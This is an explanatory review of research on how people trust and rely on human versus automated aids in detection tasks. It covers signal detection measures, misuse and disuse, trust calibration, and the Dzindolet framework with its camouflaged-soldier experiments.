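# Trust in human and automated aids in detection tasks

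## Detection tasks, decision aids and what calibrated trust means

In a detection task, a person decides from noisy evidence whether a target is present, such as a soldier in a photograph of open country, a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a scan. This person, the operator, often has advice from an aid, which may be a computer program or another human. Researchers want to know how operators judge these two kinds of aid and how they use them, and the judgement does not always match the use.

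*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial in which an operator sees a photograph of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for about three-quarters of a second. About half of the photographs contain one soldier, camouflaged to some degree, and the rest contain only terrain. Then either the word "present" appears with a red circle, or the word "absent" with a green one. The experimenters explain that this advice comes from a program that scans the photograph for contrasts that suggest a human being, and the operator knows that the program makes mistakes. The operator has also been told beforehand that reporting a soldier who was not there and overlooking one who was are equally serious errors. The operator now has unlimited time to say whether there was a soldier, but can no longer see the photograph.

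### Sensitivity and criterion

The trial can end in four ways. If the soldier was there, "present" is a hit and "absent" is a miss. If there was no soldier, "present" is a false alarm and "absent" is a correct rejection. The same four labels apply to the aid's judgements.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, splits performance into two parts, sensitivity and the criterion. Heeger explains them in his lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, using the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour. Scans with tumours make a stronger impression on the radiologist on average, but the impressions vary, and some healthy scans look worse than some diseased ones. The criterion is the strength of impression above which the radiologist reports a tumour. Sensitivity is how far apart the impressions from healthy and diseased scans lie, relative to their spread.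 Two radiologists with equal training can have the same sensitivity and still disagree about many patients, because one is more worried about missing a cancer and the other about needless surgery. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better information.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

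The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose an operator reports a soldier in 84% of the photographs that contain one and in 16% of those that do not. About 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The operator's d' is therefore about 2. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the ends of the scale: 0 is chance performance and 5 is close to perfect. (The formula assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width.)

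The measure of the criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. For this operator the sum is zero, so c is zero and the operator is not biased toward either response. A more cautious operator with the same d' of 2 might have 69% hits and 7% false alarms, for a c of about +0.5. A more eager one might have 93% hits and 31% false alarms, for a c of about −0.5. Anyone who counted only hits would rank the eager operator far above the cautious one, although the two are equally good at telling soldiers from scrub.

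This mistake is easy to make. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses the well-known drop in detections when people watch for rare targets over a long period. Researchers have often attributed the drop to fading sensitivity, but a stricter criterion would also reduce detections. False alarms can distinguish the two explanations, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion becomes stricter. But in many of these tasks, false alarms are so rare from the start that they have no room to drop, so researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

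Reliability, the share of an aid's judgements that are correct, is a cruder measure than d', but it is the one experimenters usually give to operators. When half of the photographs contain a soldier and the aid is not biased towards either answer, d' can be calculated from reliability, and an aid that is right 93% of the time has a d' of about 3. Reliability is a poor guide to sensitivity when targets are rare. If one bag in a hundred holds a weapon, a program that labels every bag "absent" is 99% reliable but cannot detect weapons.

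### Misuse and disuse

Operators can rely on an aid too much or too little. The common terms for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Dzindolet and colleagues quote their definitions of misuse as "over-reliance on automation" and disuse as "underutilization of automation", and tie both terms to what a rational decision maker would do. Misuse is relying on an aid when one's own decisions would be better, and disuse is failing to rely on it when doing so would bring a better result. Both errors are also possible with human advice, though the definitions mention only automation.

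Other researchers apply the words to single trials. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), disuse means rejecting correct advice and misuse means accepting incorrect advice. These definitions make counting easier, but they can classify the same behaviour differently. If an operator who is right 80% of the time alone always follows an aid that is right 90% of the time, ten trials in a hundred will count as misuse by the single-trial definition. Yet following the aid was sensible, because it gave ten more correct answers than ignoring it would have. Comparing the aid with the operator's own ability seems a better way to judge whether the operator behaved reasonably, since nobody can tell during a trial whether the advice is wrong.

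### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a widely cited review by Lee and See (2004), distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Beliefs about the aid shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid, but the person may not act on that intention. An operator who trusts an aid may have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

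Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities, tends to lead to misuse, while distrust, or trust that falls short of them, tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See add a requirement they call resolution. An operator who trusts a 60% reliable aid about as much as a 90% reliable one has poor resolution and cannot be well calibrated to both.

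In an invented example, an operator who judges 80% of photographs correctly works first with an aid that is 90% accurate and then with one that is 60% accurate. The operator's errors are independent of the aid's. When the two disagree, the operator adopts the aid's answer half of the time, whichever aid it is. The table sorts 100 trials with each aid by whether the advice was right and whether the operator's final answer followed it.

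| | Final answer follows the advice | Final answer goes against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | Correct decision: 81 trials with the 90% aid, 54 with the 60% aid | Under-reliance: 9 trials with the 90% aid, 6 with the 60% aid |
| **Aid wrong** | Over-reliance: 6 trials with the 90% aid, 24 with the 60% aid | Correct decision: 4 trials with the 90% aid, 16 with the 60% aid |

The operator gets 85 trials right with the 90% aid, but would have got 90 by always following its advice. With the 60% aid, the operator gets 70 right, but would have got 80 by ignoring it. The operator was equally willing to defer to both aids, which was too little for the more accurate aid and too much for the other. High trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and an intervention that raises trust in all aids will help with some and do harm with others.

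The example also depends on the operator's own accuracy of 80%. A colleague who was right only 55% of the time would do better to follow even the 60% aid. Calibration in Lee and See's sense compares trust only with the aid's capabilities. To decide whether to rely on the aid, operators must also compare it with themselves, and Dzindolet and colleagues call the result of that comparison perceived utility.

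In the left-hand column of the table, the operator's answers match those of the 90% aid on 87 trials, but this overstates reliance because the two would have given the same answer on 74 of those trials anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe this problem in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems. Simple counts of agreement cannot separate the influence of advice from answers that already matched. Twenty of the 22 studies avoided the problem by having participants answer alone, then see the advice, then choose whether to revise. Researchers can then look only at trials where the first answer and the advice differed, and measure how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were right rejected bad advice. In the invented example, both figures are one half for both aids, which is the pattern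 expected from an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the aid in half of their disagreements.

Telling good advice from bad is itself a detection task, in which the targets are the aid's errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, scores it that way, counting the correction of a false statement as a hit and the "correction" of a true one as a false alarm. The paper treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient towards the advice, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A test that counted only the errors people caught would reward those who distrust everything. The analogy helps separate an operator's criterion for accepting advice from the ability to tell which advice is wrong. A general appeal for "more trust" or "less trust" can shift the criterion, but it doesn't improve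 that ability.

### Three ways of asking whether people trust an aid

Researchers can ask people what they think of an aid, record whether they follow it from trial to trial, or offer them a reward and have them choose whose decisions it will depend on. Reports often call all three measures "trust", but their results can differ.

Researchers who ask people how much they trust an aid usually use a rating scale. Ratings are easy to collect and capture the attitude itself, but a score of five out of seven doesn't correspond to any obvious level of performance by the aid. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explanations that accompany AI advice, identifies a related problem: much research still measures trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. One remedy is to ask for a judgement that can be checked. Dzindolet and colleagues,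 for instance, had participants estimate how many errors their aid would make in the next 200 trials, which an experimenter can compare with the true count. Even an accurate estimate doesn't show how the person will use the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

Observing people's choices measures reliance directly, but has the overlap problem already described. The timing of the advice also matters. Advice given before the operator answers, as in the trial at Fort Sill, can influence the answer or replace the effort of forming one. If the advice comes afterwards, the operator may be reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to. Studies that time the advice differently could therefore report quite different levels of reliance on the same aid.

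The stake is the least familiar of the three methods. In some of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants judged all the photographs by themselves and saw the aid's decision only after each answer. At the end they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's. They therefore had to compare themselves with the aid overall, and could not take its advice on the hard pictures and ignore it on the easy ones. An operator willing to consult an aid might still refuse to be replaced by it. The choice also made little difference to the reward, since someone who is right 80% of the time would gain an average of only 50 cents by choosing an aid that is right 90% of the time. Some participants said they relied on themselves because a reward should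 reflect their own work, a reason that concerns fairness and doesn't show how good they thought the aid was.

A person can rate an aid highly and follow it often, yet refuse to stake a reward on it, without contradiction. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users go along with an AI's predictions. Two studies that seem to conflict over whether people trust machines may have measured different things, so it helps to check that first.

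### Why compare machines with human advisers

An operator who neglects a good automated aid may distrust machines, or may be bad at taking advice from anyone. Researchers cannot determine which from an experiment with only an automated aid.

There is plenty of evidence that people generally give advice too little weight. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with over 17,000 participants. People made an estimate, received someone else's and could then revise their own. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the advice when its description was neutral, and 48% when the description suggested high quality. If two people are equally accurate and err independently, the best revision is the midpoint between their estimates, so even advice with a good description got slightly less weight than an equally accurate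 adviser's should. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists proposed causes, including that people stay anchored to their first estimate and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Neither cause is specific to machines. These studies concern numerical estimates, though, and people can't move partway towards advice when they must decide whether something is present or absent.

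Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to detection in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence tracked that accuracy. Participants adjusted to the different advisers but gave too much weight to their own judgement, even when the experimenters told them how accurate they and the adviser were. Not knowing the aid's quality therefore cannot fully explain why they underused the advice.

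There may also be an effect specific to machines. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people used the advice of an automated aid with a d' of 3 much less efficiently than pairs of human collaborators used each other's. The result is suggestive, but a human partner differs from a program in many ways. Lee and See note that trust between people is reciprocal, since each person knows the other is forming an opinion of them, and that people attribute intentions to each other that machines lack.

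A cleaner comparison holds the advice constant and changes only what operators believe about its source. Lee and See describe an early case by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a fellow operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump for everyone. The decision to delegate followed trust more closely when participants thought the controller was a machine. When they thought it was a person, those who believed they appeared less trustworthy to others were more likely to hand the pump over.

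## Theories of how people judge an aid's usefulness

In Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's experiment, what people considered when deciding whether to give up control of the pump depended on who or what they thought would take over. A theory of reliance has to specify what people consider and how they weigh it. The theory most closely tied to detection tasks is the Framework of Automation Use, which Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2001.

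Sorkin and Woods (1985) used signal detection theory to show that the criterion at which an aid does best alone is not always the one at which the aid and its operator do best together. This contradicted designers' assumption that a more reliable aid would make the pair more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore studied how operators decide whether to rely on an aid, and drew their explanation from research on groups of people, which often achieve less than their members could. Mosier and Skitka (1996) had already suggested that people over-rely on machines to save thought, because they see the machine as an authority, or because they feel less responsible for a shared result. The framework of Dzindolet and colleagues keeps these cognitive, social and motivational causes, and mainly adds that operators compare the aid with themselves.

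### Perceived utility

The operator estimates how often the aid is right and how often they would be right without it. The aid's perceived utility comes from comparing the two estimates. It is high when the aid seems better than the operator, who should then rely on the aid, and low when the aid seems worse and the operator should work without it. Both estimates can be wrong, and the framework proposes a typical error for each.

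People tend to overrate themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues cite evidence from social psychology that people exaggerate their contribution to joint work, expect to finish more tasks than they can, and are overconfident when they negotiate. None of this evidence concerns detection, so applying it to operators searching photographs is an extrapolation. If it holds, operators will underestimate the aid's utility and tend towards disuse.

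Operators also tend to expect too much of machines. Before working with an aid, an operator can judge it only by stereotypes. Dzindolet and colleagues think these favour machines, since their own participants predicted nearly faultless performance from a program that searched for soldiers. However, Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry reported in 1973 that people's first expectations of automation are negative. Overrating the aid should lead to misuse, but overrating oneself has the opposite effect, so the two errors can cancel out. An operator who rates both themselves and the aid ten points too high will still be correct about which is better.

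People may be slow to correct their estimate of an aid's accuracy as they gain experience with it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on three unrelated tasks with a simulated AI system that was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the task. The participants saw the correct answer after every trial, yet they revised their beliefs about the system's accuracy only about half as much as the evidence warranted. They also carried beliefs from one task into the next. On average, participants whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Each task had only ten trials, so their beliefs might have become accurate with more practice.

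The framework's most distinctive prediction is that making an aid more reliable will not increase its use unless the operator comes to believe it is more reliable than they are. Suppose an aid improves from 70% to 80% correct, and the operator judges this improvement accurately but believes that they themselves are right 85% of the time. The framework predicts no change in reliance, because the operator still considers the aid less accurate than themselves.

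Now suppose that the operator is overconfident and is really right only 75% of the time. It was sensible to ignore the old aid, which was right 70% of the time, but still ignoring the new one, which is right 80% of the time, is disuse and loses five correct answers in every hundred. An operator who also overrated the aids, taking 70% for 80% and 80% for 90%, would correctly switch to the new one.

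The prediction is most plausible when the operator must choose one whole set of answers, as with the cafeteria coupons. When advice comes trial by trial, an operator who is right 85% of the time overall will be surer of some photographs than of others. If they think they have a 75% chance of being right about a photograph, the 80% aid is worth following but the 70% aid is not, provided that the aid is as accurate on such photographs as on the rest. An operator who made this comparison for each photograph would therefore follow the improved aid more often, even though it was still less accurate than they were overall. Dzindolet and colleagues do not distinguish between these two cases when they state their rule.

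Dzindolet and colleagues use the rule to explain some conflicting results. Riley (1994) and Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) found that people relied more on more reliable automation, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did not. Their participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task, and they over-relied on it whether it was right a constant 87.5% of the time or a constant 56.25%. Under the framework, reliability matters only when it changes whether the aid or the operator seems better. This implies that participants in the monitoring study thought even the less reliable system was better than they were, but Dzindolet and colleagues cite no measure of what participants thought of their own monitoring. Participants watched the automation more carefully when it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman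 (1997) suggested a simpler explanation, that everyone may have begun with the same trust and only the fluctuations reduced it.

### Other routes to reliance

The framework includes several influences that can override perceived utility. One is automation bias, Mosier and Skitka's term for using a machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the extreme case, the operator adopts the aid's answer at once, while in milder cases the operator still thinks about the problem but gives the answer too much weight. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none.

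Automation bias should produce over-reliance when advice arrives before the operator has formed a judgement, and have no effect when it arrives afterwards. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to use human advice as a shortcut in the same way, despite the bias's name. Their evidence is indirect. With the soldier photographs, misuse was more common than disuse when the advice came first, and less common when it came last. But the experiments also measured reliance differently, through errors on single trials in one case and the choice of whose answers would earn coupons in the other, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

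Operators may also rely on themselves because they want to feel in control, even if the control is an illusion, or because they feel a duty to do so, like the participants who thought a reward should reflect their own work. Either motive should lead them to choose their own answers even when they believe the aid's are better. The framework does not limit these motives to automated aids, and in the soldier experiments more people cited a duty to rely on themselves when their aid was human.

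The remaining influences work through effort. People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Dzindolet and colleagues treat the operator and the aid as a group of two. They take their account of effort from Shepperd's expectancy-value theory, which has three parts:

- **Expectancy** is the belief that one's own effort is needed. Harkins and Petty (1982) asked people to think of uses for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. Group members produced fewer ideas than people working alone when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob, a harder task on which each person's ideas seemed to matter more. An operator who thinks the aid is better will feel dispensable and leave the work to it, so perceived utility affects reliance through effort as well as through trust.
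- **Instrumentality** is the belief that the group's success will bring a reward. In one of Shepperd's studies, people performed worse when success gave them one chance in 200 of a reward than when it gave them seven in ten. A soldier who thinks that the battle will not turn on this particular soldier and computer should likewise make little effort and rely on the aid.
- **Outcome value** is the importance of the result minus the cost of working for it. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks raise the cost and should therefore increase reliance. In a second study by Parasuraman and colleagues, over-reliance appeared only among participants who had two other tasks to do by hand. The trouble of switching between manual and automatic work is also a cost, but it favours whichever the operator is already using.

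When the result matters more, the operator will probably work harder and rely less on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that disuse may be a greater problem than misuse in combat. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems.

### Rival accounts of trust

Muir (1987, 1994) based her theory of trust in machines on theories of trust between people, in which trust grows as someone proves predictable, then dependable, and finally inspires faith about situations that have not yet arisen. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, note that researchers have commonly adapted such staged definitions from personal relationships to automation. Muir expected trust to fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly while the machine worked well. Her theory does not compare the machine with the operator, so for the aid that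 improves from 70% to 80%, it suggests that trust and reliance will rise once the operator notices, whatever the operator thinks of their own ability.

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports two tests of Muir's model in a simulated industrial process. The model captured some important aspects of trust in machines, but operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. This suggests that trust in a machine is close to perceived reliability, and that the moral side of trust between people, such as the expectation that someone will put another person's interests first, plays a smaller part.

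In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Some preferred manual control and others automation, and most kept to their choice throughout a session. They rarely changed it after failures. If reliance followed trust as Muir described it, failures should have led them to change. Lee and Moray proposed that people choose between manual and automatic control by weighing trust in the automation against confidence in their own ability to do the task. Dzindolet and colleagues drew on this result, and their concept of perceived utility is based on much the same comparison.

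The two versions can still make different predictions. If reliance rises gradually with the difference between trust and self-confidence, an improvement that narrows the gap from 15 points to 5 should increase reliance somewhat. In the framework, reliance does not increase until trust exceeds self-confidence.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people managing a warehouse or detecting hostile ships used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. This supports the idea that people weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves. Making the warehouse task harder did not increase automation use, but it did not lower self-confidence either, as would be expected if difficulty affects use only through self-confidence. In the first ship experiment, Patton measured trust and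 self-confidence only at the end, so using the automation may have shaped the ratings instead of the other way round.

Other evidence suggests that people don't give equal weight to their beliefs about an aid's accuracy and their confidence in themselves. Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each trial whether they wanted to answer themselves or let the AI system answer. Beliefs about the system's accuracy predicted these decisions better than self-confidence did. It is unclear whether self-confidence had a separate effect. According to the paper's abstract, it reduced delegation among people with the same beliefs about the system, but according to the introduction, it did not.

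Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) define trust as the operator's estimate of the probability that the aid will perform correctly in a given situation. In Muir's theory, predicted reliability accompanies trust but is not the same thing. Cohen and colleagues' definition makes trust easy to check, since an experimenter can compare the estimate with the aid's record. It also allows an operator's trust in an aid to differ between an open hillside and dense scrub. Dzindolet and colleagues object that a predicted reliability means little without a standard. An aid that is right 80% of the time is valuable to an operator who expects to be right 60% of the time, but nearly useless to one who expects to be right 95% of the time. This objection concerns how well trust predicts reliance, not how trust is defined. Operators could compare their trust in the aid, in Cohen and colleagues' sense, with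 their own expected accuracy, and a separate estimate for each situation would also help with the problem of photographs that differ in difficulty.

### Recognition, appraisal and action errors

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) sorts the mistakes behind misuse and disuse by the stage of the decision at which they occur. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise they can choose between the automated and manual options. In an appraisal error, the operator sees the choice but misjudges how useful one or both options are. In an action error, the operator knowingly chooses the option with the lower expected outcome.

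Overrating oneself and expecting too much of machines are both appraisal errors. Keeping one's own answers out of a sense of duty, while believing that the aid's are better, is an action error. Extreme automation bias could be a recognition error, if the operator adopts the advice without ever thinking to search for themselves. Distinguishing these errors is useful because they can produce the same behaviour but need different remedies. If an operator ignores a good aid because they overrate themselves, an accurate report of both scores could change their mind. An operator who already knows that the aid is better would learn nothing new from that report.

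Whether a choice is an action error depends on what counts as an outcome. A participant who gives up 50 cents to be paid for their own work has made an error if only money counts, but may not have made one if they value earning the reward.

### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema offers an explanation for why people who start out with a high opinion of an aid later neglect it. A schema is a general belief that people apply to new cases, and this one holds that machines, unlike people, hardly ever make mistakes. On its own, that belief should produce misuse. However, an operator who holds it expects occasional mistakes from a human adviser, while a machine's mistake contradicts the belief. If the operator also thinks that a machine either works or is broken, a single error suggests that it is broken. The operator may then judge the aid to be less reliable than themselves,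 at which point the framework predicts disuse.

This theory predicts that, before any experience with either aid, people will expect an automated aid to perform better than a human one. It also predicts that trust will fall more steeply after an error by the automated aid than after an equally serious error by the human aid.

The second does not follow from the first alone, as a standard model of learning shows. Biswas and colleagues used the model as their benchmark for rational learning. It treats a person's starting belief as though it came from some number of imagined past trials, n. If the person thinks that an aid is right with probability b and then sees it make an error, the belief becomes:

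new belief = b × n / (n + 1)

A large n makes the belief hard to shift. The figures in the table are invented.

| Aid and firmness of belief | Before any error | After one error | After two errors in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, n = 19 | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| Machine, n = 19 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Machine, n = 4 | 95% | 76% | 63% |

When people hold their beliefs about the machine and the human equally firmly, one error lowers their estimate of the machine by about five points and of the human by about four, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. Their estimate of the machine would fall much further only if their high expectations of it were also easily changed. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* introduced a questionnaire for the schema and accordingly treats high expectations and all-or-none thinking as separate components. So evidence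 that people expect a lot from machines doesn't show that they are unforgiving when machines fail.

The last row also shows why it matters when an experimenter measures trust. After one error, people have lost far more trust in the machine than in the human, but they still think the machine is better. The machine falls behind only after the second error. After a single error, the result therefore depends on whether the experimenter compares levels of trust, which favour the machine, or changes in trust, which favour the human.

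Under the schema, human and automated aids differ in what people expect of them. In their review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), Madhavan and Wiegmann conclude that people tend to apply the norms of dealing with other people to "intelligent" machines, but perceive and react to automated aids somewhat differently from human teammates. They also propose a single framework for how trust in both people and automated aids develops.

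Both parts of this conclusion have support. Lee and See describe research in which dominant people preferred a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred one that said "Perhaps you should do this", much as people are drawn to others with personalities like their own. In contrast, *The dynamics of trust* reports the pump experiment, in which delegation followed trust less closely when the partner seemed to be human.

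Madhavan and Wiegmann suggest giving automated aids features that lead operators to respond to them as they do to people. They expect this to make operators' responses more predictable and to improve how people work with machines. Such features would not necessarily make operators' reliance more appropriate, because people also give too little weight to other people's advice.

### What would count against the framework

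The framework has more than a dozen inputs, and Dzindolet and colleagues do not specify how much weight each one has. Operators may neglect a good aid because of overconfidence, a wish for control, a sense of duty or high stakes, and they may follow a bad one because of high expectations, automation bias, tiredness or boredom. The framework can therefore explain almost any result once it is known. *Humans and Automation* (1997), which introduced the terms misuse and disuse, had already warned that the use of automation is hard to predict because factors interact and people differ widely.

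Some of the inputs can also affect reliance in opposite ways. A harder task lowers the operator's accuracy, which should make the aid more attractive if it stays accurate. But a harder task also makes the operator's effort seem more necessary, which should reduce reliance. Without knowing which effect is stronger, a researcher could use the framework to explain either more or less reliance.

The framework has a similar problem with stakes. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that large rewards and penalties make people work harder and rely less on the aid, which risks disuse. Yet they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced the disuse in their own experiments. The two predictions may be compatible. Participants in those experiments had already judged every photograph when they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn the coupons, so neither choice took more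 effort. A larger reward would have given them more reason to pick the more accurate set. But Dzindolet and colleagues would have to add to their framework that higher stakes increase reliance when effort is equal and decrease it when relying on the aid saves work.

Findings on workload fit the framework only loosely. Pearson (2016) describes an experiment in which 126 participants chose the safest route for a military convoy after receiving conflicting advice from an automated tool and a person. As workload increased, trust in the automation decreased. The framework predicts that busy people will rely more on automation because they have less effort to spare, but it doesn't explain why they would trust it less. People may still rely on a tool they trust less when they have no time to do the work themselves, so the result doesn't refute the framework.

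*Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that operators used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Reliance can increase and still be lower than an aid's usefulness justifies, so this result doesn't rule out that operators rely more on a clearly superior aid. It is also consistent with the framework, which predicts only the direction of a change in reliance.

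The rule about overtaking is easier to test. An experimenter could ask participants to estimate their own accuracy and the aid's, then improve the aid while keeping its accuracy below each participant's estimate of their own. Participants should answer before seeing the aid's advice, to exclude automation bias, and then have to choose either all their own answers or all the aid's. If more of them chose the aid after the improvement, the rule would be wrong. The estimates have to come from individuals because an improved aid that is still less accurate than the average participant will be more accurate than some.

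Another test would start from people who accept that the aid is better but still choose to rely on themselves. The framework can attribute their choice to duty or control, but participants' written reasons are weak evidence for either, since people may justify a choice after making it. A stronger test of duty would give the coupons to a stranger, so that participants could not feel they ought to earn their own reward. If they still chose themselves just as often, that form of duty could not be the reason.

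## The camouflaged-soldier experiments

The claim that people rate machines highly and then decline to rely on them comes in large part from *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002). The paper reported three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Lawton, Oklahoma, and each student took part in only one. The same researchers had submitted a manuscript on this work to a journal in 1999, and their 2001 report on the Framework of Automation Use takes many of its examples from it. They therefore already had the results when they wrote the framework, so the experiments illustrate it better than they test it.

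### What students expected of each aid

In what was probably the first experiment, students learned that they would judge 200 slides and see an aid's decision before giving each answer. Half expected the decisions to come from the "contrast detector", the program that scans photographs for signs of a human being, and the rest expected them to come from the previous participant. Both groups learned that their aid was not perfect, then estimated how many errors it would make.

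On average, students predicted that the program would make 14.19 errors and the person 46.17, or that they would be about 93% and 77% correct. If neither aid favours "present" or "absent", these predictions imply that students expected the program to be about twice as sensitive as the person, with a d' of about 3 compared with 1.5.

The forecasts don't include how accurate the students expected to be themselves, which perceived utility also depends on. But the previous participant was presumably much like them. Unless students thought they would make less than a third as many errors as a typical participant, they began the task believing that the program was more accurate than they were and, under the framework's rule, should have been ready to rely on it.

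The two labels also differed in implied expertise. The researchers described the program as written for this task, whereas nothing suggested that the previous participant was especially skilled. Participants might have forecast much better performance from an experienced army scout. High expectations of machines are also not universal. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) found more trust in human than in technical support across three experiments.

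### Choosing whose answers would count

In the second and third experiments, students saw the aid's decision only after they had answered and rated their confidence. After all 200 slides, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and their aid had made. For some of these students the totals were about equal, and for others the aid had done far better. All the students then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would earn the cafeteria coupons, and explained the choice in writing.

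Most students chose to rely on themselves rather than the automated aid. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) found that 81% did so even after learning that the aid was far better than they were. Moes and colleagues (1999) found a rate of 67% among students who knew that the aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Beck and colleagues (2000) found a rate of 83% in another experiment in which students received the advice after answering.

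Suppose a student made 40 errors in the 200 trials and the aid made 20. If their errors were independent, then on ten randomly chosen trials the aid's answers would earn more than the student's about 62% of the time, the same about 21% of the time, and less about 16% of the time. A student who chose their own answers would therefore probably earn less, but more than a third of the time they would earn at least as much.

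The students reported more favourable views of automated aids than of human ones, yet they were more likely to disuse the automated aids when they had to choose. To explain this reversal, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines are nearly faultless.

The forecasts show how the schema could work. If an aid made 30 errors in 200 trials, that would be about twice as many as students expected from the program and about a third fewer than they expected from a person. The same record would therefore disappoint students if the aid were a program and pleasantly surprise them if it were a person.

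But this explanation doesn't easily account for the students who received the final totals, since they could tell from the two error counts which set of answers was better, without relying on a schema. The schema could still matter if they doubted the totals or gave more weight to vivid memories of the program's mistakes. Otherwise, the 81% must have had some other reason for choosing their own answers, and their choice would be what Beck and colleagues call an action error.

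Some of the disuse seemed to come from misjudgement. In a 2000 follow-up with the same procedure, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found less disuse when students received feedback on the contrast detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end, or both. However, the 81% shows that such information could still fail to persuade a large majority.

The advice-last procedure may also have made the aid look worse than it was. Students who did not learn the right answer after each trial could not tell when the aid was wrong. They saw only that it disagreed with the answer they had just committed to, and anyone who trusted their own eyes would blame the aid for most of these disagreements. Even a perfect aid would disagree on one slide in five with a student who was right 80% of the time. Students who refuse an always-correct aid, such as the one Batka and colleagues used in 2003, could therefore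 be reacting to mistakes they think it made.

### The reasons students gave

The written justifications help somewhat in deciding between these accounts. In one experiment, 24 students with human aids (43.64%) and nine with automated aids (16.67%) said they relied on themselves because they felt morally obliged to. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". The percentages imply groups of 55 and 54 students, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

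This difference runs against the main result. If more people felt a duty to refuse a human aid, human aids should have been neglected more than automated ones, but they were not. Whatever put students off the automated aid must have outweighed this sense of duty, which makes the reversal more striking but also harder to explain. The schema may have been strong enough, but the justifications don't measure its strength.

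Students in both groups may also have felt the same duty, but those with the program may have written about it less. A student who thought the program was poor could give that as a reason without mentioning fairness. Students with a human aid, whose errors seemed forgivable, would have had that reason less often. This explanation fits the schema better, since the duty percentages would then depend on what other complaints students had.

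A third possible explanation is that earning coupons from another student's answers felt like taking credit for that student's work, while earning them from a program's answers did not. If so, the coupon choice would underestimate how much students valued human advice. They might have used it more freely if they could have consulted it slide by slide, with no question of who deserved the money.

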